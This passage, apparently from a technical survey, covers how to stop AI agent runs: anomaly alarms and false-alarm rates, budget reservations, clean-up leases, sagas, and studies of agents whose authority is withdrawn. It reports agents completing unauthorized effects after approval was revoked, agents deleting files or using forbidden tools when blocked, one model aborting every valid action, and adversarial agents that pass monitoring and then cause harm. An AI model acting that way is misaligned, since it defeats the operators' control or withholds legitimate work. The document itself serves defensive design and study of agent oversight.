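This gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on similar runs is below the maximum. It requires no examples of failure, but it does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

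To test the alarm on new runs, Kumar and colleagues held back a third group of successes and repeated the process with 200 random divisions. With the maximum false-alarm rate set at 0.10, the mean rate was 0.056 and the recall (the share of failures that triggered an alarm) was 0.41. The false-alarm rate exceeded 0.10 in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% the method allows. A simpler alarm that used only the token count had a recall of 0.34.

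CURA worked best on long, unproductive runs. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% of those in browser tasks, and none of the five in document and media-player tasks. The runs it missed typically ended quickly with a confident but wrong claim of success.

An alarm can also become unreliable when the agent's model changes. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. A monitor that Dubey calibrated on one model raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs on another, and recalibrating it on the new model restored its accuracy. An orchestrator should therefore store the model version with each alarm threshold and, after a model update, stop terminating runs on that alarm until someone recalibrates it.

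### Detection speed

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) tests a method that compares groups of measurements with their recent averages and uses a Mahalanobis distance to find unusual combinations. In simulated runs that drifted from their goal, the method detected the drift in 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds, and the false-alarm rate fell from 4.5% to 0.9%. At those speeds, the billing run would make about 11 calls before the alarm instead of 25.

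These results rest on ten simulated repetitions, and Shukla's figures are not fully consistent. The saving for goal drift is 6.7 seconds, but elsewhere the paper reports savings over fixed thresholds of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across anomaly types. CURA's warnings came a median of 31 steps before a failing run ended. That figure isn't comparable because it doesn't measure how long the run had already been going wrong.

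The time to compute a score matters if the gateway has to wait for it. For *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small model to recognise sequences of steps that don't suit the task or don't make sense. It takes 32 milliseconds per check, compared with 557 to 892 for language models acting as judges. The billing run makes a call every half-second, so only the small model could check every call in time. However, the small model is less accurate on longer sequences, and most of a billing run would count as long.

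### Four correct stops and 559 false ones

When harmful agents are rare, most alerts from even a fairly accurate alarm are false. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, 10 of which are harmful, and uses an alarm with CURA's held-out rates. This is only an illustration, because CURA detects failed tasks, not harm.

- Of the 10 harmful runs, the alarm stops $10\times0.41\approx4$.
- Of the 9,990 harmless runs, it stops $9{,}990\times0.056\approx559$.

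Fewer than 1% of the stops are correct, and six harmful runs continue. On the OSWorld tasks, where a fifth of the runs failed, the same rates would give about 29 correct alarms and 16 false ones. A larger share of the alarms would be correct because failed tasks are much more common than harmful runs.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999) showed that false alarms limit the usefulness of intrusion detection systems, and estimated that one might need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.6% to about 0.04% for half of the stops to be correct.

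It would also be hard to show that an alarm had reached such a rate. By the formula of Sadhuka and colleagues, certifying a maximum rate $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$ takes at least

$$n=\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

healthy runs. For 95% confidence, that is 29 runs at a rate of 10%, about 7,500 at 0.04% and about 300,000 at 1 in 100,000. All of them have to come from the same kind of agent, so a company that changes models every few months may never collect enough.

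A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Dubey measured a language-model judge that detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. If its errors were independent of the alarm's, stopping only the runs that both flagged would reduce false stops from 559 to about 29, but also correct stops from four to about two.

### Responses short of termination

With so many false alarms, the orchestrator needs responses that do little damage to a healthy run. If $p$ is the probability that a flagged run is harmful, the expected cost of a response $r$ is

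$$(1-p)\,c_r+p\,d_r,$$

where $c_r$ is its cost to a healthy run and $d_r$ is the damage a harmful run can still do. The best response is the one with the lowest total. In the example, $p$ is about 0.7%, so terminating a run is better than ignoring the alarm only if the damage prevented is at least 136 times the cost of a wrong stop.

| Response | In the billing run | Cost if the alarm is false | What a harmful run can still do |
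|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | One call every ten seconds | The migration falls behind | Make 18 calls in a three-minute review |
| Narrow the lease | Reading only, with no writes or e-mails | Writing waits for the review | Read private data |
| Pause for review | The gateway refuses every call, but the process and conversation remain | A delay of three minutes, or longer if reviewers are busy | Cause effects that bypass the gateway |
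| Terminate | The orchestrator also ends the processes and cancels queued work | Somebody has to restart a half-finished migration | Complete effects already past their commit point |

If every effect passes through the gateway, a pause cuts off a harmful run as quickly as termination does. Suppose a false pause costs $10 and a false termination costs $500. The 559 false alarms would then cost about $5,600 with pauses and $280,000 with terminations, for almost the same protection. It therefore makes sense to pause first and terminate after a person confirms the problem. Immediate termination is better when a run can act outside the gateway, for example with its own credentials.

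Pausing every flagged run takes a lot of staff time, since 563 reviews at three minutes each take 28 hours. The orchestrator could slow down runs with moderately high scores and pause only those that have the highest scores or can do irreversible harm. *SoK* recommends a similar range of responses, including human approval and dry runs, in which the agent's actions have no real effect. It also advises preserving the session state for investigation.

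Kumar and colleagues found that ending each run at its alarm saved 28% of the output tokens but reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. When they instead used a more sensitive alarm setting and had a stronger model step in after an alarm, the share rose to 84.5%. Part of this gain came from giving flagged runs a second attempt, so it doesn't measure the alarm's effect alone.

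A milder response than stopping the run still has to fix the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs. In 31% of them, a deviation was flagged but no response removed the error. Dubey had more success returning flagged runs to their last fact-gathering step and rerunning them from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that only tried again. In the billing run, this method would restore the agent's conversation but wouldn't recall an e-mail already sent.

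### The case for and against automatic stops

People are often too slow to limit the damage. In the earlier example of the billing agent that wrote wrong amounts, 360 of its 410 calls happened while an engineer was deciding what to do. An automatic pause would have prevented those calls and still left the engineer to decide whether to terminate the run.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested how quickly an alarm can cut off an agent. The alarms came from traps, such as a canary credential, which is a fake key that no legitimate user should need. In a cloud test, a client logged in to a decoy server, and the server's alert led the gateway to revoke that client's access. The gateway refused the client's next request within 303 milliseconds of the login, although the client held a valid token. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. The billing run would make at most one call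 in 303 milliseconds. That figure comes from a single test and excludes the time before an agent touches a trap. In another test, agents used the canary credential 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it.

Anyone who can fake such an alarm can stop legitimate runs. Ghifiardi's gateway therefore accepts only signed alerts less than 30 seconds old and processes each one only once. It rejected the forged and repeated alerts in the test. The gateway should also enforce the stop. The remote kill switch in *BekchiAI* relies on software beside the agent that regularly checks for commands, so it might not stop an agent whose software has frozen.

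The strongest argument against automatic stops is that they will often stop healthy runs. UT Austin's lecture notes *Intrusion Detection* warn that people may disable or ignore a system that raises frequent false alarms. Once an operator disables the alarm, it no longer stops the faulty runs either.

Canary credentials should produce far fewer false alarms than a behavioural score, because most healthy runs never come across one. But in one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi concludes that using the fake key is strong but not conclusive evidence, and favours revocation that affects only one client and ends after 15 minutes. The tests used small models and a mock service, so they can't show how often a current agent would make this mistake.

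Although the canary worked quickly, it prevented no more exports of protected records than closing the leak did. In 60 sessions, attacking agents exported records in all 20 where the service leaked a real key, in none of the 20 where Ghifiardi had closed the leak, and in none of the 20 where a canary had replaced the real key. In 19 of the 20 canary sessions, the canary also identified the attacking agent and led to that agent's revocation.

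### An adversary who adapts

The guarantees of CURA and the anytime-valid test limit false alarms on healthy runs but don't ensure that a harmful run is caught. Kumar and colleagues measured recall on an agent that wasn't trying to avoid detection, and they make no claim about agents that are. They also advise against ever training an agent against its own monitor, because the agent could learn to evade it.

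Singh (2026) proves a more general limit in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. No test can distinguish an adversary from a healthy system if their behaviour during the test is statistically identical. An adversary can therefore pass even a stricter test and do harm once the observation ends. For this reason, an orchestrator should keep monitoring a run until it ends, even if the agent has passed every earlier check.

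In Singh's experiments, continued monitoring with permanent revocation cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks against an adversary that could see the monitor's rule and current score. Revocation also meant that the agents carried out fewer tasks, so some of the reduction came with a loss of useful work. Limits that don't depend on a score still apply to an adversary that looks normal. For example, a billing sub-agent with a lease for 40 actions can't take a 41st without a renewal.

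## Stopping a run when its budget runs out

A budget, like a cap on actions, can stop a run even when its behaviour looks normal. The stop depends on how much the run has spent, which is awkward to track because nobody knows what a model call costs until it ends.

### What a budget counts

Operators budget money, time, actions and tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge for them. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that runs language-model agents and tracks the tokens, tool calls and dollars they use. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system on which agents run, also tracks the data a run reads and writes, its processor time and its memory use.

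Actions are the easiest to control because each call uses one unit. Time is harder because work can continue after the wait for a call ends, and the operator has to decide which time counts. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, counts only the time its agents spend working. Otherwise, a two-minute limit could expire while the user was away.

Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that a call's token use is unknown until the call returns. A monitor that enforces a token or money budget by adding up costs after each call can therefore block the next call, but not the one that exceeds the budget. If the billing run has one cent left and makes a seven-cent call, the monitor detects the overrun only after the money is spent.

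In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026), who also tested the frameworks' stop controls, gave an agent stuck in a retry loop a two-cent cap and ran it 30 times under each of five existing controls. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and two counted costs after each call. The agent exceeded the cap in every run under all five. It never did so under Khan's own library, which checks the highest possible cost before each call. In a related test, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap with one of Anthropic's models, because they don't restrict how much each step costs.

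### Reserving the cost before the call

The remedy is to set money aside first and work out the real cost later:

1. **Estimate** the highest cost of the call.
2. **Reserve** that amount, or refuse the call if it doesn't fit.
3. **Call** the model, with a limit on how much it may write.
4. **Settle** by recording the real cost.
5. **Refund** the rest of the reservation.

If $\hat n$ is a high estimate of the tokens in the request, $m$ the limit on the tokens in the answer, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token, the reservation is

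$$r = p_{\text{in}}\,\hat n + p_{\text{out}}\,m,$$

and the call may go ahead only if

$$S + H + r \le B,$$

where $S$ is the money already spent, $H$ the total of all open reservations and $B$ the budget.

Suppose sub-agents A, B and C share the 30 cents that the billing run has left for work. Requests cost $5 per million tokens and answers cost $25. The orchestrator estimates that each request will use at most 12,000 tokens and allows 2,400 for each answer, so it reserves 6 + 6 = 12 cents per call.

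| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserves 12 cents | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| B reserves 12 cents | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| C requests 12 cents and has to wait | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| A's call ends and cost 7 cents | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| B's call ends and cost 8 cents | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| C reserves 12 cents | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| C's call ends and cost 7 cents | 22 | 0 | 8 |

All three sub-agents now request another call. None of the calls fits in the remaining 8 cents, and there are no open reservations that could bring a refund, so the orchestrator begins to close the run. A counter that checked only whether any money was left would allow all three calls, and at the same prices, spending would reach 44 cents.

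The orchestrator could also lower the limit on the answer's length until the call fits the remaining budget. *Concordat* caps each answer at the number of tokens that remain. Here, 8 cents would cover the request and an answer of 800 tokens. That may be enough for a short tool call, but a longer answer would be cut off, and the money would have been spent on something the run couldn't use.

Settlement is difficult when the orchestrator doesn't know what happened to a call. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation if it has proof that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reservation. It also charges usage to the process that caused it and to every process above that one, so a sub-agent can't get around the run's budget by starting more sub-agents.

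### When two requests see the same balance

The check and the reservation have to be a single step. In the earlier example from Peng and Wu, a team that had spent 9 of its 10 credits ended up spending 11 because two requests passed the check before either transfer changed the total.

With an atomic reservation, the first request raises the committed total to 10 as part of the check. No credit is then left for the second request, even if the first transfer hasn't happened yet.

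Peng and Wu tested 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. About 80 went through on average without coordination, but exactly 50 did with either reservations or a lock on the team's budget. Reservations did better than locks and rechecks when a transfer had to wait one second for approval. A system with reservations completed every pending transfer, while one that rechecked the budget after the wait lost them all because competing transfers had used the money.

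Each budget needs its own check and charge, done in one step. In Peng and Wu's simulated purchasing workflow, a Microsoft toolkit checked and charged every agent's daily cost in one step, and no agent exceeded its daily limit. It checked the team budget separately from the purchase, and one team overspent in every run.

Khan reproduced the race with live model calls. Three sub-agents ran in parallel, and each reserved 31 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). In all but one design, each call actually cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69.

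| Design | Cap | Calls per run | Spent per run | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| The same in the language Rust, with a shorter prompt | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three parts | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three parts | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

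The model's settings made its answers nearly identical each time, so the 30 runs are close to one observation repeated. They demonstrate the mechanism but can't show how often it causes trouble. The version without a lock overspends only if three calls cost more than the cap. The result with the shorter prompt is therefore weak evidence for the lock, because three such calls would have cost about 3 units and could not have exceeded the cap even without a lock.

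The safe designs also left work unfinished. With the lock, two sub-agents gave up immediately, although the first call's refund would have left 37 units, enough for another reservation. Splitting the cap gave each sub-agent 20 units, so none could make a call. An orchestrator should therefore let refused calls wait for refunds, and split a budget only if each part covers at least one reservation. It also has to reject negative amounts. An early version of *Concordat* accepted them, so a parent could increase its own budget by allocating a negative amount to a child.

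Khan's library relies on Rust's compiler, which can ensure that a program uses a value at most once, so a program that hands the same budget to two sub-agents doesn't compile. This protects against a programmer's mistake but doesn't make the cap tighter. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates also stayed under the cap in all 30 runs. Most agent frameworks use Python, where developers still have to implement the lock correctly themselves.

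### A catalogue of 63 incidents

Khan also searched the issue trackers of 21 agent projects on GitHub for reports of overruns in real use, using terms such as "infinite loop" and "token limit". Each project had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs. Khan found 167 candidate reports and kept 110. Each had to describe a loss or a jump in token use, explain a specific failure, or include a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents. In most of the others, maintainers acknowledge a missing control or users request one.

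A second person classified the entries without seeing the original labels and matched 89% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84 out of a possible 1. Both people sorted the entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. The figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping by Khan, so the high agreement supports it only indirectly.

Retry loops caused 27 of the 110 entries, and missing or wrong cost figures caused 22. Prompts that kept growing and growth in stored data caused 13 each. Another 12 came from frameworks with no working control on total spending, and 11 from delegation to several sub-agents. These numbers are rough, because the kappa for agreement on causes was only 0.44. For example, a retry loop that continues because a framework ignored the retry limit could be classified under retry loops or under frameworks with no working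 control.

One user lost about $2,150, the largest reported loss and most of the catalogue's total. A Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. In another report, a single call consumed as many as two million tokens. Maintainers fixed some of the bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone stopped the overrun before a user had paid for it.

The catalogue doesn't show how often overruns happen, because Khan chose the projects partly for having such reports and nobody knows how many runs their users completed without trouble. It also omits closed products and incidents that companies kept private. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found likely cases in 12. Overruns therefore seem to affect many projects, but the share of runs that overspend is still unknown, and only one person classified the second set.

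### The price of a safe estimate

Reservations keep a run within budget only if no call costs more than its reservation, so the estimates have to be high. For some providers, Khan's library counts every byte of a request as a token. For Anthropic's models, it doubles the estimate, because in one test the real count was 1.88 times the estimate. It also assumes the model will write as much as the output limit allows.

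By default, this reserves four to six times the real cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of very high estimates pulled up the mean. A self-adjusting estimator lowered the median to 2.1. Having the provider count the tokens first brought the reservation within about 10% of the real cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That would slow the billing run considerably, because it makes a tool call every half-second.

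High estimates can end a run before its budget is spent. In a trial with a five-cent cap, Khan's library completed 22 of 40 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but was less than the average reservation. A single agent leaves roughly one reservation unspent, which hardly matters with a budget of $20. It matters more if the operator has to pay reserved amounts in advance. Khan calculates that 1,000 runs a day at 50 cents each would then tie up $3,000 a day.

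### Costs that the count misses

Reasoning models generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and providers charge for them. Khan says this reasoning is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and warns that the limit on the answer may not cover it. This seems to depend on the provider. OpenAI says its output limits include reasoning tokens, so reserving enough budget for the full limit should be sufficient for its models. Where it isn't, Khan recommends setting the provider's own limit on reasoning and adding the cost of reaching that limit to each reservation.

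Stopping a run often means cancelling an answer, which can also hide the answer's cost. Models usually send an answer piece by piece and report the token count at the end, so the count may never arrive if the orchestrator cancels halfway, although the provider still charges for the work. When the count is missing, a gateway from Anthropic charges one token for every four characters already sent. Anthropic calls this a floor, and it may leave out hidden reasoning. Charging the full reservation is safer for keeping within a cap.

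A provider may also report too few tokens, as four bug reports in Khan's catalogue describe. Khan simulated 1,000 runs at each level of underreporting. When the provider reported half the real cost, 666 runs exceeded the cap, and when it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138%. Checking the count against the real bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun to 23%, but operators can do this only if the provider publishes its charges quickly enough.

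### In the agent's code, at a gateway or at the provider

A check in the agent's own code can apply to one run or even one sub-agent. Docker's agent software sets limits per session, and Amazon's AgentCore service can limit the steps, time and tokens of each invocation. A run can still exceed its limit. In an example from Docker's documentation, a run capped at $0.0300 stops after spending $0.0312. Code in one process also can't count what sub-agents on other machines spend. Khan sketches a shared service that would lease part of a budget to each machine, but hasn't evaluated it.

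A gateway can count the spending of every agent whose requests must go through it. Anthropic's gateway checks a developer's total before each request and adds the cost after the response. It doesn't reserve any of the budget for requests in progress, so several parallel requests could pass the check before their costs are added. Its limits apply to a developer's daily, weekly or monthly spending, not a single run's. If the gateway can't reach its database, it lets requests through by default, though an administrator can set it to refuse them.

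An agent can't evade a provider's limits as long as it uses that provider's models. But none of these limits is exact, and most cover far more than one run. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes the closest match to a per-run limit, a dollar cap on a single agent session. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes monthly hard limits, as well as alerts that don't stop anything. The hard limits are a change from the soft limits described in an older forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. The table also draws on Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

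| Limit | What it covers | How spending can exceed it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session budget (Anthropic) | One agent session | The request under way finishes | The session pauses |
| Monthly limit (Anthropic) | An organisation or workspace | A limit on the default workspace may miss agent sessions | Requests fail until next month or until somebody raises the limit |
| Hard limit (OpenAI) | An organisation or project, per month | Some requests get through while the limit takes effect | Requests fail until next month or until somebody raises the limit |
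| Spend cap (Google Cloud) | One service in one project, per month | Requests under way finish, and cost reports arrive late | New requests fail until next month or until somebody lifts the cap |

The delays can be expensive. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that its project caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that users pay for any overrun. If each of the billing run's tool calls follows one seven-cent model call, the run would spend another $84 in that time. Khan recommends AWS budget actions, which can withdraw access automatically, as a strong limit for agents on AWS's Bedrock service. But AWS says its budget data typically updates only every 8 to 12 hours, so the 50-minute run could finish before its spending appeared in the data.

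An agent program can also mishandle a provider's refusal. When an organisation reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, requests return the same error type as when it sends requests too quickly. Waiting a few seconds helps if the requests were too fast, but if the cap has been reached, retries will fail until the next month. The orchestrator should read the more detailed error code and stop retrying when it indicates the monthly cap.

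For a single run, reservations are probably best handled by a gateway that holds the only key to the provider. All the sub-agents then draw on one balance, and none can bypass the gateway. The provider's limit is a useful backstop if the gateway fails, but its delay makes it unsuitable as the main control.

### Keeping money back to close the run

A run that has spent its whole budget can't end in an orderly way. Its sub-agents can't report which records they were working on, and the main agent can't write a handover for the person who has to finish the job. Khan's catalogue includes a similar problem in OpenAI's agent framework. A maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now", when asked how a run could end gracefully after reaching its turn limit.

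The orchestrator should therefore set aside a closing reserve $K$ at the start and admit ordinary calls only if

$$S + H + r \le B - K.$$

In the billing run, each of the three sub-agents might need one call to list its unfinished records, and the main agent might need two to check the lists and write the handover. At 12 cents each, these five calls require a reserve of 60 cents. The 30 cents in the earlier example would then be what remained after subtracting this reserve. The reserve stays small if ordinary software handles steps that need no model, such as cancelling queued e-mails or revoking tokens.

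The agents must not be able to spend the reserve on normal work, or a retry loop will use it up before the run closes. The orchestrator can hold the reserve separately, stop admitting new work, and only then release it. Other limits need a margin too. If closing takes two minutes and 20 tool calls, the run must stop normal work while it still has at least two minutes, 20 calls and leases that permit those calls.

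The provider's limit should be higher than the run's whole budget, including the reserve. If the two were equal, a small counting error could make the provider refuse the closing calls. A monthly limit can cause the same problem when other runs have used most of it.

A pause reduces the need for a reserve but doesn't remove it. When an Anthropic session reaches its budget, the company keeps the files, tool state and conversation, and the work continues if somebody raises the cap. Docker's software instead ends the run permanently. Even during a pause, the billing records stay divided between two systems, and a provider's hold may expire before anyone approves more money. The reserve pays for putting such unfinished work into a safe state.

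## Leaving unfinished work in a safe state

A run needs spare money, time and calls at the end because killing it at the wrong moment can do damage. Suppose the orchestrator kills the billing agent after it has copied half of a customer's invoices. Neither system now holds a complete and current record. If the agent had just charged the customer's card, the company has taken a payment with no order or invoice to explain it. If the agent had locked the old record and the lock never expires, staff can't correct that record until somebody finds and releases the lock.

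### Block first, kill later

An orchestrator can avoid most of this damage by taking two steps before it kills the processes:

1. **Block.** The gateway refuses every new effect under the run's ordinary leases, and the orchestrator freezes the run's queues and timers.
2. **Close.** For a limited time, a clean-up program or the agent itself finishes or undoes whatever is half done.

The system kills the program as soon as clean-up ends or its time runs out. A signal such as SIGTERM also gives a program time to clean up, but unless ordinary work is blocked, the program could spend that time on it.

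Clean-up lengthens the stop window. If the block takes five seconds and the clean-up may take a minute, the run can still change things for up to 65 seconds, although it can make only clean-up calls for the last 60. The orchestrator should log when the block took effect as well as when the clean-up finished, since an employee who withdrew access will want to know when the ordinary work ended.

| Trigger | Allow time to close? | When to skip it |
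|---|---|---|
| Budget exhaustion | Yes, using the closing reserve | Rarely, since nothing suggests that the agent is doing harm |
| Policy change | Usually | When clean-up would do the harm that the new rule is meant to prevent, as when the new billing system corrupts every record it receives |
| User revocation | Yes, if somebody other than the user can authorise the clean-up | When only the user could authorise it and the user doesn't agree |
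| Anomaly alarm | After a pause, if a person finds an ordinary fault | When an attacker controls the agent or its effects can bypass the gateway |

If the second step is skipped, a person or a trusted program still has to find the half-moved records in the gateway's log and fix them after the kill.

### A lease that covers only clean-up

Clean-up requires permission to write, and an agent could use that permission to continue its task. If the lease allows the agent to "finish open records", it can open another record and finish that one too. The orchestrator should therefore freeze the list of open work when the block takes effect.

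Suppose the billing run is moving 500 customers at about 12 calls each, and each of the three sub-agents is halfway through a customer. Finishing those three customers takes about 18 calls, or nine seconds at the normal pace. The clean-up lease might read:

- Goal and phase: close the three half-moved customers.
- Resources: those customers' records in both systems, and the locks that the run holds on them.
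- Permitted effects: complete or delete the copies, add a missing invoice, release the locks. Charges, refunds, e-mails and new sub-agents are not on the list.
- Number of actions: 30.
- Expiry: one minute after issue, with no renewal.

The orchestrator issues this lease under a new epoch, so every older permission stays invalid. After a user revokes access, the lease must also rest on someone else's authority, such as the company's right to keep its records in order.

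An ordinary program should hold the lease wherever possible. Releasing a lock takes no judgement, and a program with fixed steps won't follow an instruction planted in a customer record. If a model has to write the handover, it needs only read access.

### What a checkpoint restores

Many agent systems save checkpoints so that a run can go back to an earlier state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems by what they save. LangGraph saves the framework's own state, such as messages and pending steps. The coding agent Cline saves the project's files. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, saves the whole sandbox, including the memory of running programs.

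Restoring a checkpoint of this kind does not undo changes the agent has made in outside systems. If the orchestrator returns the billing agent to a checkpoint from before a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may charge the customer again, much as a resumed LangGraph node can create a second invoice.

After a restore, parts of a run's state can also come from different times. Cline lets a user restore the files and keep the current task history. The history may then record that the files passed a check, although the restored older version never did. Before resuming a run, an orchestrator should therefore compare the checkpoint with the gateway's log of completed effects.

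### Sagas

Undoing outside effects takes new actions. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a way to organise them in databases. A database can make a group of changes all-or-nothing by locking the data until the group is complete, but if the group takes hours, other transactions that need the data have to wait. *Sagas* proposes splitting the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that was completed.

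In the notation of DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, each step $T_i$ has a compensating step $C_i$. A saga of $n$ steps that stops after step $j$ therefore ends in one of two ways:

$$T_1,\,T_2,\dots,T_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1,\dots,T_j,\;C_j,\dots,C_1.$$

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. According to Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?*, a compensation reverses the practical effect of a step but doesn't necessarily restore the exact earlier state. For example, a refund returns the customer's money, but their statement shows both the charge and the refund.

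Splitting the transaction makes each step visible as soon as it commits, so a colleague may read a half-moved record and act on it. The compensation won't reverse what the colleague did, and it could destroy their work if it deletes a copied record they have since corrected. A compensation should therefore check the record's version first, just as an ordinary write should.

Compensations can fail too. The orchestrator should save each compensation $C_i$, with the details needed to run it, before it runs the transaction $T_i$. If it ran $T_i$ first and crashed before saving $C_i$, it could leave an effect that no program can reverse. Each compensation should also be safe to repeat, so that a lost reply doesn't lead to two refunds.

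### Closing the billing run

Ten minutes into the billing run, about 100 of the 500 customers have moved and three more are halfway through the move. The mail worker has sent 200 of its 500 notices. Suppose the agent has also charged one of those three customers for an overdue balance but has not yet recorded an invoice.

| Work in progress | Can it be reversed? | What closing it takes |
|---|---|---|
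| Locks on three old records | Yes | Release them |
| Three unfinished copies | Yes | Delete them if nobody has edited them, or complete them |
| 290 queued e-mails | Yes | Remove them from the queue |
| Ten e-mails that the worker has taken from the queue | Only those it hasn't sent | Refuse them at the worker and get a report on each |
| A charge without an invoice | Only by compensation | Add the invoice, or refund the charge with a person's approval |
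| 200 sent e-mails | No | Send a correction where one is needed |

The amount of work to undo depends on where a saga begins and ends. If the whole migration were one saga, stopping it would require moving 100 finished customers back, which could take another 1,200 calls and ten minutes. If each customer is a separate saga, those 100 are complete and only three need attention.

The sent e-mails are the most serious problem. The worker has sent 200 notices but only about 100 customers' records have moved, so it has told roughly 100 people about a move that hasn't happened. The company can write to them again or let a new run move their records soon. It could have avoided the problem by leaving the irreversible step until last and sending each notice only after that customer's record had moved and passed a check. Stopping the run would then have left some customers without a notice, which is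 easy to fix.

### How agents respond to notice and refusal

An orchestrator can also tell the agent that its authority has changed. In the study that proposed commit-time authorization, Santos-Grueiro tested how much this helps. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice with their next tool result, and some had a tool for checking the current status.

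The table shows the runs in which an agent completed its task with an unauthorized effect when no gate was in place. Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused some of its requests.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
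| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent's ordinary tools couldn't have revealed the change, so the first column doesn't measure only carelessness. But in the other 14, where the tools could have revealed it, every model still completed more than half of its answered runs with an unauthorized effect. The status tool helped GPT most because GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models did so in at most half of theirs.

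Giving notice worked very well for GPT, Fable and Sonnet and less well for Qwen and Gemma. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had requested the write together with the preparatory step, so the notice came too late. A model that followed instructions more reliably would also have failed if it had grouped its calls this way.

Agents can also be too cautious. In a separate test, the models saw whether a prepared action was still valid and had to commit or abort without checking again. GPT committed 4 of 215 invalid actions but aborted all 54 valid ones. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid actions.

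An agent may still have useful work to do after a refusal. GPT, Fable and Sonnet were refused 12 times in the OpenHands release test. After 11 of those refusals they published to staging, a separate target with its own approval, and after the other they stopped. The release instructions named staging as the fallback, so the test doesn't show that these agents can find an alternative themselves, only that they can follow one they are given. None of them had checked the approval before trying to publish.

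Recovery was less reliable in the 18 service tasks. Each model could have regained authority in 42 of its runs behind a gate, for example by meeting a changed condition. GPT regained it in 30 of those runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

Notifying an agent therefore avoids refused attempts and gives it the chance to choose a permitted route. Notice can't replace enforcement, because the agent may have sent the write before the notice arrives, or may ignore the notice. For the billing run, the gateway should block first, and the orchestrator can then send the agent a notice listing what it may still do.

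### Redirecting an agent instead of killing it

According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the security company Check Point argues that many agents may not need to be killed if they can recover from a refusal. Check Point considers hijacked agents much rarer than agents that pursue their task too persistently and use a forbidden tool or delete files when they meet an obstacle. Killing such an agent also ends its useful work. Check Point warns that users may start to circumvent security controls that interrupt their work too readily. It would steer the agent back to its task and keep the kill switch as a last resort.

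Steering adds an explanation to a refusal. In *OSGuard* (2026), a second model checks each on-screen action an agent proposes. If the model blocks an action, it gives a brief reason, and the agent proposes a different action from the same state. The prompt in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) also lets the agent give up if no revision could make the action safe.

In Check Point's experiment, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection. Check Point has an interest in the result, but an academic test supports the same conclusion. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on shopping, coding and everyday tasks in which some of the text it read contained an attacker's instructions. It compared three ways of responding to a forbidden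 action against having no defence.

| Response to a forbidden action | Change in task success |
|---|---|
| End the run at the first violation | −36.2% |
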